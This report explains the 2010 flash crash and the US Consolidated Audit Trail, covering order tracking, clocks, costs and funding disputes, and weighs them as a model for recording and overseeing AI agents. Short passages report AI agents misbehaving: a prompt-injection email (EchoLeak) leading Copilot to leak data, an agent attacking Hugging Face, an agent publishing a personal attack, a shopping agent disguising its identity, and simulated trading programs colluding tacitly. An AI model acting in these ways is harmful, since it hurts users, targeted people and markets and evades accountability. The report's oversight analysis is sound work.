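# Audit trails and pre-deployment testing for AI agents: lessons from trading regulation

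## Why are trading rules proposed as a model for AI agents?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to buy and sell shares and other financial instruments, with little or no human involvement. The London School of Economics cites estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of trades now happen this way. Since 2010, regulators in the United States and the European Union have required the firms behind these programs to keep detailed records of their orders, state who or what produced each one, test the software and be able to stop it. Several writers now propose these rules as a model for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction.

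### From a share order to an AI agent

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 50,000 shares in one company. Only member firms can trade directly on a US stock exchange, so the fund sends an order to a broker-dealer, a firm licensed to trade securities for clients or for itself. The order is a short message in a standard format that states which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, how many, and the lowest acceptable price if the fund sets one. The broker-dealer passes the order to an exchange, whose computers match it with orders to buy. Any part of the order that isn't matched stays at the exchange until a buyer arrives or the fund changes or cancels the order. Traders call the supply of waiting orders liquidity, and when liquidity is low, a large sale pushes the price down sharply.

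For that reason, few sellers would send all 50,000 shares to the market at once. They can pay an intermediary to sell them, enter smaller orders by hand, or use a trading algorithm that sets the timing and size of each order based on price, time or volume. A staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described this as a choice about how much human judgment to involve, according to a summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). An algorithm might split the fund's order into hundreds of pieces and spread them over a dozen venues, where the buyer is often a program too. High-frequency traders, for instance, run programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long.

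An AI agent also acts for somebody else, but it can do far more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in information, plans several steps, acts through software tools, checks the outcome and adjusts. A chatbot only produces text, so any action is left to the person. A trading algorithm typically takes in only the numbers its designers chose and can only place, change or cancel orders. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works out its own steps from an instruction in ordinary language and can do whatever its tools allow, such as sending an email, buying something or changing a company's code. Outsiders can also redirect it by planting instructions in what it reads. The paper gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (since patched) that could let a specially written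 email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

Systems can be agents to different degrees. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, is quoted on the page for the Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024) comparing agents to dials, with a system becoming more agentic as the dials turn from 0 towards 11. Trading algorithms and AI agents also overlap. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of compliance controls for trading agents, cites a customer help page from the US broker Robinhood called "Trading with your agent".

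### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most of these comparisons draw on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted about half an hour. Worries about European debt had already pushed the main US share indices down by more than 4 per cent that day. Liquidity was also falling in the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. The value of its waiting buy orders fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30 p.m.

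At 2.32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the SEC and CFTC staff, its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

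High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and began reselling them at 2:41. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The algorithm responded only to volume, so it sold faster. There were few other buyers, so the high-frequency traders sold mostly to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose.

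By then the fall had spread to shares, as traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought E-Minis and sold shares to offset them. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that paused automatically after a large price move. Once staff had checked the market, a significant number of these firms withdrew altogether. For some sell orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholders as low as one cent that market makers post to meet a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled all of these trades after the market closed.

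The pauses helped in the E-Mini but did harm in the share market. The E-Mini halt applied to everyone and gave buyers time to return. In the share market, many firms halted separately, and although each halt was sensible for the firm concerned, together they removed the buyers all at once.

People still disagree about who or what was to blame for the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that later studies concluded high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges covered "spoofing", which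 means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and Sarao had placed orders for thousands of E-Mini contracts just before the crash.

Regulators took months to establish even the basic sequence of events on 6 May 2010. CFTC and SEC staff published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The minutes of a May meeting of the CFTC and SEC (2010) attribute the delay to the enormous quantity of data that staff still had to compile and review. Thomases writes in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators worked for four months on records that did not match and were sometimes wrong or inaccessible.

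The SEC described the problem in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release in which it adopted its remedy. FINRA and several exchanges each kept an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. The trails differed in format and coverage, so regulators could not in practice follow an order once brokers had split it, merged it with others and sent it to another market. The trails also did not identify the customer. A separate system named customers but recorded only completed trades, so it had no record of changed or cancelled orders, such as those a spoofer places intending to cancel them.

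### Four duties: record, identify, test, and limit or stop

Today's trading rules developed piecemeal in the US and Europe. In the EU, most are in MiFID II, the main law on investment firms and trading venues, in force since January 2018, and in RTS 6, which sets detailed rules for trading algorithms under that law.

| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Record each order | SEC Rule 613 | MiFID II record-keeping and reporting rules |
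| Identify who or what is behind it | SEC Rule 613: codes for customers and firms | MiFID II: codes for people and for algorithms |
| Test before use | FINRA guidance, Regulatory Notice 15-09 | RTS 6 |
| Limit or stop | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |

The SEC proposed Rule 613 on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, and adopted it in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that tracks each order from its origin to its execution or cancellation. Each entry records the time, the terms of the order, the customer and the firm handling it. The CAT covers shares and listed options, but not the E-Mini futures in which the crash began.

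The SEC requires firms to report codes for customers, brokers and exchanges, but not for the program that made the decision. European rules also require an algorithm tag, a code that identifies the algorithm responsible. This difference is important for AI agents because an investigator may need to know which system acted as well as whose it was.

American law is weakest on testing because the FINRA notice on supervising algorithmic trading is only guidance, while RTS 6 is binding.

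Limits and stops have a firmer basis in both US and EU rules. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, requires broker-dealers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests an error. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) stresses that these checks must also stay under the broker-dealer's "direct and exclusive control". *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) explains that the EU's RTS 6 requires similar checks before an order is sent, as well as a kill switch that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

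Regulators saw the danger of unchecked market access before anything spectacular happened, and the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010. Accounts of the rule often get this history wrong. *Type-Checked Compliance* places it after the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to faulty software in August 2012, but Markets Media's *Regulation and Exchange Technology Putting Up Guardrails* was already describing the rule's central element as final that July. That element is a ban on "naked sponsored access", in which a client trades under a broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. Markets Media called the ban a direct response to the flash crash, although the SEC had proposed the rule before the crash.

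### The case for the analogy

Zittrain used the flash crash to introduce the problem of AI agents in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a July 2024 article for *The Atlantic*. He discussed the article that October in Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024), *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*. Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Google Cloud, compared high-frequency trading with agentic AI in a May 2026 blog post. Central bankers have come to similar ideas from the financial side, as in Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025).

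Part of the argument concerns speed. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and act on it within fourteen seconds, and on 6 May the intervention that came in time was automatic. The speed comparison is weak, though, because agents can be slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured one academic system, TradingAgents, at more than four minutes per decision. The lack of human supervision is a better parallel, since even a slow agent can still do a lot of damage overnight with nobody watching. Qi and colleagues point out that people increasingly supervise agents intermittently, and that a minor error early in a long run of steps can grow into an action with serious effects.

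The comparison is stronger on how programs interact. The selling algorithm followed its users' instructions, and as far as anyone knows, most of the programs trading against it did the same. The crash came from their interaction, which no single firm had tested or could have seen in its own records. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the crash as a case study for this reason. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which adapts the same case, predicts that AI agents would have more flexible ways to exploit such events and might trigger them deliberately.

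Some simulation evidence suggests that learning programs can coordinate without being instructed to. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports work by Dou and colleagues in which simulated speculators, trained by trial and error, kept their profits above the competitive level with no agreement or communication between them. An investigator looking for intent would find nothing in such a case, and software that checks each action against a rule would miss the coordination too. The investigator would need to see all the participants' actions side by side, which is a better argument for a consolidated record than the argument from speed.

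It can also be hard to establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. In 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that its own agents were behind it. In another case, described in Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used piece of free software. The agent's operator probably did not want to be found.

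Commercial disputes raise the same difficulty. JOLT Digest reports that Amazon alleges a shopping agent made by Perplexity passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity* reports that companies have no common way to establish whose agent they are dealing with, or which person or firm is accountable for its actions. Regulators in 2010 were better placed because they could at least find the broker behind an order, though they often could not see the customer.

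None of this shows that the trading rules work, though some writers assume they do. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which treats trading firms as a precedent for AI governance, states that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes. But the passage it quotes in support only proposes supervising the largest high-frequency traders more closely, and includes no count of crashes.

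### Where the analogy may fail

Financial markets have features that AI agents may lack, and experience with trading can help to answer the questions this raises. Every order on a US stock exchange arrives through a firm that can lose its licence, and it is unclear who would fill that role for an agent that a private person runs at home. Orders are standard messages with a few fixed fields, and it may be hard to keep an equally uniform record of emails, purchases and changes to code. Brokers and exchanges form a small number of gateways where a check can catch everything, but agents on the open internet may not pass through anything similar. A broker can cap the size of an order, while a harmful email has no obvious quantity to cap. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) object in *The Agentic Regulator* that the rules banks use to check their models assume a fixed algorithm that is validated once,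 whereas agents keep changing. A test before launch may therefore be of little use for such a system. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of 6 May after the market closed, but it is unclear who could reverse most of what an agent might do.

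## How does the Consolidated Audit Trail follow an order?

Each exchange and broker-dealer reports to the CAT only its own handling of an order. A central processor then joins these reports into one history of the order. Earlier systems also collected reports from many firms, but regulators had to do most of the joining themselves.

### What regulators had before

For several decades, broker-dealers answered regulators' questions about trades on paper forms called "blue sheets", after their colour. The SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with an electronic format in the late 1980s, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Electronic blue sheets name customers but cover only completed trades, and when the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, they generally gave the date of a trade but not the time. Each broker also took customers' names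 from its own records, so one customer could appear under several names. Regulators had to ask each broker separately, and the SEC estimated that reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests.

A 1996 settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), which recorded orders. By 2012 OATS covered orders for all exchange-listed shares, but only while FINRA's member brokers were handling them. It left out what happened on the exchanges, orders that registered market makers placed for themselves, and all options. FINRA added data from some exchanges, but about 2 per cent of the OATS data on exchange orders matched nothing in the exchanges' own data. Options exchanges had a separate audit trail from 2000, but each exchange kept its data in a different format.

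OATS was also slow. Each day, FINRA ran more than 40 billion checks on the incoming data and rejected almost 425,000 reports. Firms had up to five business days to correct certain errors, and surveillance across firms typically began five business days after the data arrived. Some errors were never corrected, such as when one broker reported sending an order and a second never reported receiving it. Between November 2011 and February 2012, about 0.5 per cent of each day's reportable events remained unmatched in this way, and the rate over a longer 26-month period was more than twice as high.

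These weaknesses held up the SEC's work on the flash crash. Its staff tried to rebuild the share market's order books, the lists of waiting orders at each price, from OATS and the exchanges' trails. They could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. They turned to data from four exchanges, with more than 5.3 billion records, and after nearly five months had reconstructed an estimated 90 per cent of the day's activity.

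### What firms must report, and by when

In 2010, the SEC proposed that firms report in real time and attach one identifier to each order that would stay with it from start to finish. Brokers and exchanges objected to the burden, and the SEC dropped both requirements in the final rule. Firms have until 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day to report, and each can keep its own order codes, provided that the central database can link them afterwards.

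Twenty-six exchanges, FINRA and their member broker-dealers must report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, but customers do not. Firms must file a record when they receive or originate an order, route it to another firm, accept it from one, change it, cancel it or execute it. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), the manual for brokers' reports, is more than 400 pages long. It has separate record types for each of these events and for others, such as moving an order between desks in the same firm or splitting it into "child" orders.

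The timetable below comes from the SEC's 2012 release and its order of 27 March 2026, which changed parts of the plan that governs the CAT (SEC, 2026). Days are counted from the trade, and times are Eastern.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Firms send in their records |
| Day 1, noon | The processor finishes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send in corrections |
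| Day 5, 8 a.m. (day 6 under the 2026 order) | Regulators receive corrected and linked data |

Regulators can search the records before they are linked. The processor used to supply provisional links by 9 p.m. on day 1, but under the 2026 order it makes them only when a regulator asks, which generally takes up to 14 hours from day 2 onwards. After a sudden crash, regulators could expect a first set of linked records within about two days, compared with the five months they needed in 2010.

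The processor first checks whether it can read the incoming file, then whether each record has valid entries in the right fields, and finally whether the record links to those of other firms. Under the CAT NMS Plan specifications, when a link fails, the firm that filed the record and any firm named in it both receive error notices. A broker that forgot to report an order therefore learns that another firm's record names it as the recipient.

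CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the system, told the SEC in December 2025 that over the past year firms had reported only 0.82 per cent of events late, and that 0.07 per cent had needed to be linked again. Even 0.07 per cent of the 154 trillion events the CAT took in during 2024 is about 108 billion. In the first ten months of 2025, according to CAT LLC, firms sent 94.2 per cent of their repairs and corrections more than 60 days after the trade.

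### How the daisy chain works

The plan calls its method of linking a "daisy chain". Suppose that at 10 a.m. the pension fund from the previous section sends Broker A its order to sell 50,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. Exchange X sells all of its part of the order. Exchange Y sells 5,000 shares, and a minute later the fund cancels the rest. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025) covers each of these situations separately. The table combines them in simplified form, uses invented codes, and leaves out the extra records that brokers file when they cancel a route.

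| No. | Time | Reported by | Event | Firm's order code | Route code | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | New order from the fund | A1 | | 50,000 |
| 2 | 10:00:00.200 | Broker A | Route to Broker B | A1 | R1 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 10:00:00.210 | Broker B | Accepted from Broker A | B7 | R1 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 10:00:00.300 | Broker B | Route to Exchange X | B7 | R2 | 30,000 |
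| 5 | 10:00:00.300 | Broker B | Route to Exchange Y | B7 | R3 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 10:00:00.302 | Exchange X | Accepted from Broker B | X4 | R2 | 30,000 |
| 7 | 10:00:00.303 | Exchange Y | Accepted from Broker B | Y9 | R3 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 10:00:00.350 | Exchange X | Trade | X4 | | 30,000 |
| 9 | 10:00:00.410 | Exchange Y | Trade | Y9 | | 5,000 |
| 10 | 10:01:00.030 | Exchange Y | Cancelled | Y9 | | 15,000 |
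| 11 | 10:01:00.035 | Broker B | Cancelled | B7 | | 15,000 |
| 12 | 10:01:00.045 | Broker A | Cancelled | A1 | | 15,000 |

The processor first links the records within each firm. Records 1, 2 and 12 all have Broker A's code A1, so they belong to the same order. Broker B's records use its own code for the order, B7, instead of A1. The route code, R1, connects the two firms' records. Broker A sent R1 with the order, and Broker B copied it into its own report, so record 2 matches record 3. The records also name the sender and the receiver, which prevents confusion if two other firms use the same code.

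Records 4 and 5 share the code B7 with record 3, and their route codes link them to the records from the two exchanges. The exchanges' own codes link those records to the trades and to the cancellation at Exchange Y. Once the processor has connected all twelve records through their shared codes, it gives each one the same CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who searches for that identifier sees that the fund tried to sell 50,000 shares, sold 35,000 and cancelled 15,000. Neither broker filed a record of the trades, so the regulator can see this result only once all the records are linked.

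The chain is harder to build when a broker merges several customers' orders into one, because the combined order has several parents. The CAT NMS Plan scenarios include a broker that uses two unlinked internal systems to fill several customers' orders at an average price. In 2022 the CAT NMS Plan specifications noted that an exemption from linking some merged orders had been extended by a year, to July 2024.

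Since December 2024 the processor has not had to link the quotes of options market makers, firms that constantly update the prices at which they will buy and sell. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of options quotes on the public price feed rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The options exchanges still report market makers' quotes to the CAT, but regulators cannot use a CAT-Order-ID to follow them from one record to the next.

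### When a record is missing

Suppose Broker B fails to file record 3. Its other records still have the code B7, but no record links B7 to R1, so the chain splits in two. One part has the fund's order, the route to Broker B and the cancellation of 15,000 shares. The other has both trades but doesn't identify the customer. A search for the fund's sales would find none, and an investigator could trace a suspicious trade at Exchange X only to Broker B. The investigator could still ask Broker B whose order it was, as regulators had to do before the CAT.

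If Broker B sends the missing record by day 3, the processor links everything as normal. A later correction is harder to handle because regulators may already be using the two pieces with their separate identifiers. The processor once attached a late record to only one piece. It now attaches the record to both and keeps a map of which identifiers belong together, so a regulator can reassemble the order with some manual work. The processor must do this at least once a quarter for trades from the past three years and, if a regulator asks, must also rebuild the data as though every record had arrived on time.

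In December 2025 CAT LLC proposed to stop relinking late records. It argued that very few records needed relinking and that the exchanges and FINRA could do their regulatory work without it. The SEC accepted that the percentage was small but refused. It said that even a few missing links could distort an analysis, depending on where they fell, and that repairing them by hand would be slow for regulators and possibly inaccurate. The SEC has the better argument for investigations. A gap of 0.07 per cent hardly matters to someone measuring total trading volume, but an investigator usually cares about a handful of orders, and gaps may cluster in the records of a firm whose reporting software has failed.

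### When a clock is wrong

Route codes link records of the same order, but only timestamps can put events from different orders in sequence. Brokers must therefore keep their computer clocks within 50 milliseconds of the time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. Clocks used only for manual events, such as an order taken by telephone, may be off by up to one second. CertFuel's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a study page for people taking US brokers' exams, gives both limits.

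Two clocks can each be within the limit and still differ by 100 milliseconds, if one is 50 milliseconds fast and the other 50 milliseconds slow. In the worst 14 seconds of the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged an average of nearly 200 E-Mini contracts every 100 milliseconds.

Small clock errors do little harm within one chain. If Broker B's clock ran 30 milliseconds slow, record 3 would be stamped 10:00:00.180, which is 20 milliseconds before Broker A sent the order. The shared route code would still link the two records, and an analyst could tell that the order must have left Broker A before it reached Broker B.

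Clock errors can mislead an investigator who is comparing separate orders. Suppose that a third firm, Broker C, sold the same share for its own account at 10:00:00.220, and an investigator suspects that somebody at Broker B had tipped it off about the fund's large sale. By the timestamps, Broker C sold 10 milliseconds after Broker B received the order. But even with both clocks within the legal limit, Broker C could have sold anywhere from 90 milliseconds before Broker B received the order to 110 milliseconds after, so the records cannot settle whether a tip was possible. If Broker C's clock was two seconds slow, its sale would appear to come before the fund had placed its order. Broker C would then look innocent, and no link would fail to reveal the error, because its sale belongs to a different chain.

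A broker may take a manual order by telephone and then send the same order electronically. The CAT NMS Plan specifications include a marker for the electronic copy so that analysts don't count the order twice.

### How the CAT Customer ID connects one customer's orders

A CAT-Order-ID covers one order. If the pension fund also sold shares through Broker C, that sale would have its own chain and its own CAT-Order-ID, and the order codes would not connect the two orders. The CAT Customer ID connects them because it stays the same whichever broker the customer uses.

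Brokers and the CAT create the Customer ID together. Under a March 2020 SEC order, a broker puts an individual customer's social security number through a fixed formula and sends only the result, which the CAT converts again into the Customer ID. The same number always produces the same code, so the CAT can group a customer's orders from different brokers even if those brokers have never exchanged information about the customer.

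The SEC considered this code essential for catching schemes that depend on using several brokers. In wash trading, a trader is secretly both buyer and seller in a trade, to make the market look active. If the trader buys through one broker and sells through another, each broker sees an ordinary customer. A trader can also spread "layering" across brokers by placing large orders through some to move the price, trading through another, and then canceling the large orders. The SEC argued that without a common customer code, no search could find such schemes, however skilled the people writing it.

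The lack of a customer code also produced false alarms. Surveillance software that can identify only the broker combines the orders of all that broker's customers. One customer's purchases and another's sales may then look like manipulation by a single trader, while real manipulation may go unnoticed among the other customers' orders.

Regulators cannot identify a customer from the Customer ID alone. Since January 2026, when the SEC approved removing names and addresses from the CAT, regulators have had to get them from the broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets.

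### Fourteen years from proposal to completion

The SEC gave the exchanges and FINRA 270 days to produce a detailed plan, but the work took much longer. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptions from Certain Provisions of Rule 613* (2016) dates the rule to 11 July 2012 and the amended plan to 27 February 2015. The SEC approved the plan on 15 November 2016.

The exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies to build and run the database. Markets Media described Thesys at the time as an eight-year-old provider of high-performance trading technology. The exchanges and FINRA ended the contract in 2019 after what InfoReach, a trading-software company, calls "a series of missteps and delays". FINRA took over, and its subsidiary FINRA CAT still runs the system.

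In April 2020 the SEC allowed broker-dealers to begin reporting in five phases. FINRA kept OATS running until it was satisfied that the CAT was accurate and reliable enough, then retired OATS on 1 September 2021. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented.

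## What has the audit trail cost, and who should run and pay for it?

When the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, it estimated that the central system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. Their 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. These figures, from the SEC's April 2026 concept release, cover only the central system. Brokers and exchanges also pay for the software and staff that produce their own reports.

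### Why the total rose while the unit cost fell

The 2016 plan assumed that the CAT would process about 58 billion records on each of 252 trading days, or 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024.

| | 2016 forecast | Initial 2025 budget and 2024 volume |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million |
| Records or events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion |
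| Cost per million | about $3.80 | about $1.60 |

Event volume was more than ten times the forecast, so the total cost rose more than fourfold even though the cost per million events fell by more than half. At the forecast unit cost, the 2024 volume would have cost about $590 million.

The comparison is rough because it sets one year's budget against the previous year's volume, and the 2016 forecast may not have counted records the same way CAT LLC counts events. A lower unit cost also doesn't prove good management, since fixed costs are spread over more events as volume grows, and computing has become cheaper since 2016.

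The SEC attributes part of the overrun to the extra storage and processing that busier markets require. Average daily trading in US shares has settled above 10 billion shares since the pandemic, in addition to the surge in options quotes described in the previous section. A market maker's program can revise a quote at almost no cost to the firm, but the CAT must process and store every revision. Longer trading hours, which several exchanges want, could add more data. A shared record of AI agents' actions could exceed its budget in the same way, because an agent can make thousands of tool calls cheaply while whoever holds the record pays to store them.

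### What the savings orders cut

CAT LLC cannot control how many orders and quotes traders send, so it has had to save money by doing less with each record, which requires the SEC's permission. In September 2025 the SEC gave the exchanges and FINRA conditional exemptions from some of the CAT's requirements, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said at the time that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

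The exemptions removed the duty to link orders with the public price feeds, which show the best available quotes, the latest trades and any trading halts. The CAT must still supply both sets of data, but an investigator who wants to know whether a customer got the best available price now has to match the orders to the price data separately.

CAT LLC asked for further changes on 17 December 2025, and the SEC responded with its order of 27 March 2026. The previous section covers the order's effects on the timetable for linked data.

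### Who votes and who pays

The exchanges and FINRA own CAT LLC in equal shares, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. The SEC has no vote (Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch*, 2026), and neither do brokers.

A company that owns several exchanges gets a vote for each of them. The SEC listed 27 members in April 2026. Cboe and Nasdaq each had six, the New York Stock Exchange group had five and MIAX had four, so these four companies held 21 of the 27 votes. FINRA had one vote, although its subsidiary operates the database.

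The committee proposes how to share the cost, and the SEC must approve the method. The 2016 plan called for charging exchanges by market share and brokers mainly by the number of order messages they send. CAT LLC then proposed, withdrew and refiled several versions of the fee plan, while the exchanges and FINRA paid the bills themselves. In May 2020 the SEC set four deadlines to press them to finish the system. If the exchanges and FINRA missed one, they could recover less of their spending from brokers.

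In September 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that charges for shares traded instead of messages sent. It splits the cost three ways, among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchanges and FINRA. In the previous section's example, the pension fund sold 30,000 shares at Exchange X through Broker B. Exchange X, Broker B and the buyer's broker would pay the fees for that trade. The fund's 15,000 cancelled shares produced three more records but would incur no fee, because nobody traded them. A separate charge required brokers to help repay what the exchanges and FINRA had already spent.

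Under this model, a firm's bill does not reflect how much data it generates. A firm that sends a million orders and cancels nearly all of them pays only for the few that trade. Charging by message would give firms a reason to send fewer messages, but it could also discourage market makers from updating their quotes. The 2016 plan includes a warning against fees that would harm competition or market quality.

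### The court cases over fees

The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged the 2023 model in court. On 25 July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set aside the SEC's approval.

The court did not object to the three-way split, and the challengers had not argued that it was unreasonable, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). But the court did object that the SEC "did not explain or justify" letting exchanges pass their own share on to brokers as well. If exchanges had passed on all of it, brokers would have paid for a system they had no vote over. The court also faulted the SEC for leaving the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis, which mattered because those costs were already far above the 2016 estimate.

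The judges delayed the effect of their decision because it would leave the CAT with no way to divide its costs between brokers and exchanges. The decision took effect on 1 December 2025. CAT LLC announced on 25 November that it would stop sending invoices until further notice. It also warned the SEC that its members might not lend it money once its reserve ran out, and that it was uncertain whether it could keep operating without a funding model. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, had objected to a similar warning in 2023, calling it an attempt to "coerce" the SEC into approving a flawed funding model.

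CAT LLC had already filed a new version in September 2025. It kept the three-way split but added a ban on exchanges passing their share directly to brokers. An exchange could presumably still raise its other charges. Johnson (2025), a lawyer writing for FINRA, told the SEC that CAT LLC had filed this version over FINRA's objections. In December CAT LLC reworded a clause beginning "Each Participant agrees" to avoid suggesting that every member had voted for the proposal.

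Brokers opposed the new version too. In *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2025), the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for brokers, banks and asset managers, urged the SEC to reject it. FINRA and Cboe suggested a temporary arrangement while the SEC reviewed the whole system.

On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved the funding model as a temporary measure. CAT LLC and its members may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. On 24 March 2026 the American Securities Association and others returned to the Eleventh Circuit with a new challenge. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* covers new broker fees from 1 May 2026.

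### Did the exchanges' votes weaken cost control?

SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames flaws in funding and governance for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. The argument about incentives is plausible because exchanges decide on the spending, while brokers are responsible for two of the three shares of the cost under the current model. Until the 2026 model, the plan did not prevent exchanges from trying to pass on their own share as well.

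The CAT's history only partly fits this explanation. For years the exchanges and FINRA paid for the system themselves without knowing how much they would recover, which gave them good reason to economise. They also had limited control over what they were buying, because the SEC's rules and the plan it approved determined which events the CAT had to collect, how it had to link them and how quickly.

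The 2026 budget is about $92 million, or 37 per cent, below the initial 2025 budget. The exchanges and FINRA made this cut under the same voting system, after the SEC had relaxed its requirements. The court's decision may have helped by making their income from brokers less certain. The voting system was probably not the main obstacle to cutting costs, since they fell this far before anyone changed it.

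A more convincing criticism is that no single body both set the CAT's requirements and paid for them. The SEC could demand more data without spending its own money, while the exchanges expected brokers to share the bill. Bureaucracy Times summarises the SEC's own view similarly, saying that disputes over cost and priorities were hard to resolve because the body paying for the CAT never fully controlled what it did. The budget figures cannot show how much of the CAT's overrun this separation caused. The same separation could arise with AI agents if a regulator specified the records and developers had to pay to keep them.

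### The SEC's proposal to take control

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over decisions about the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it. The proposal, release 34-106950, would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight* that exchanges, FINRA and brokers would send their data to the SEC or a recipient it chooses.

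| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Rule 613 and a joint plan | Rule 17a-26 |
| Owner of the system | CAT LLC | SEC |
| Who decides how to run it | Committee of exchanges and FINRA, within SEC requirements | SEC |
| Who pays for it | Exchanges, FINRA and brokers | SEC, with money from Congress |
| What firms report | Orders, routes, changes, cancellations and trades | Substantially the same |

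A broker's daily work would change little under the SEC's proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes proposed limits on clock errors that match the current ones. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. The number of exchanges and associations responsible for the CAT had risen to 29 by the time of the proposal. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 under file number S7-2026-40.

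Press reports differ on how much the proposal would save. Randall describes it as a move to cut more than $100 million from annual operating costs. Umesh attributes that saving to exemptions and amendments the SEC had already granted, and the budgets support Umesh's account. The exchanges and FINRA had approved the lower 2026 budget by December 2025, almost a year before the proposal. Atkins also said the new rule would "encompass the changes that we have already made". The proposal would save more only if the SEC managed the system more cheaply than the exchanges and FINRA do now.

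### Who supports the change, and what could go wrong

SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal, which closely follows its own June request that the SEC take control of the CAT and fund it through the agency's budget. According to Legis1, SIFMA also suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could continue to operate the database under the new owner.

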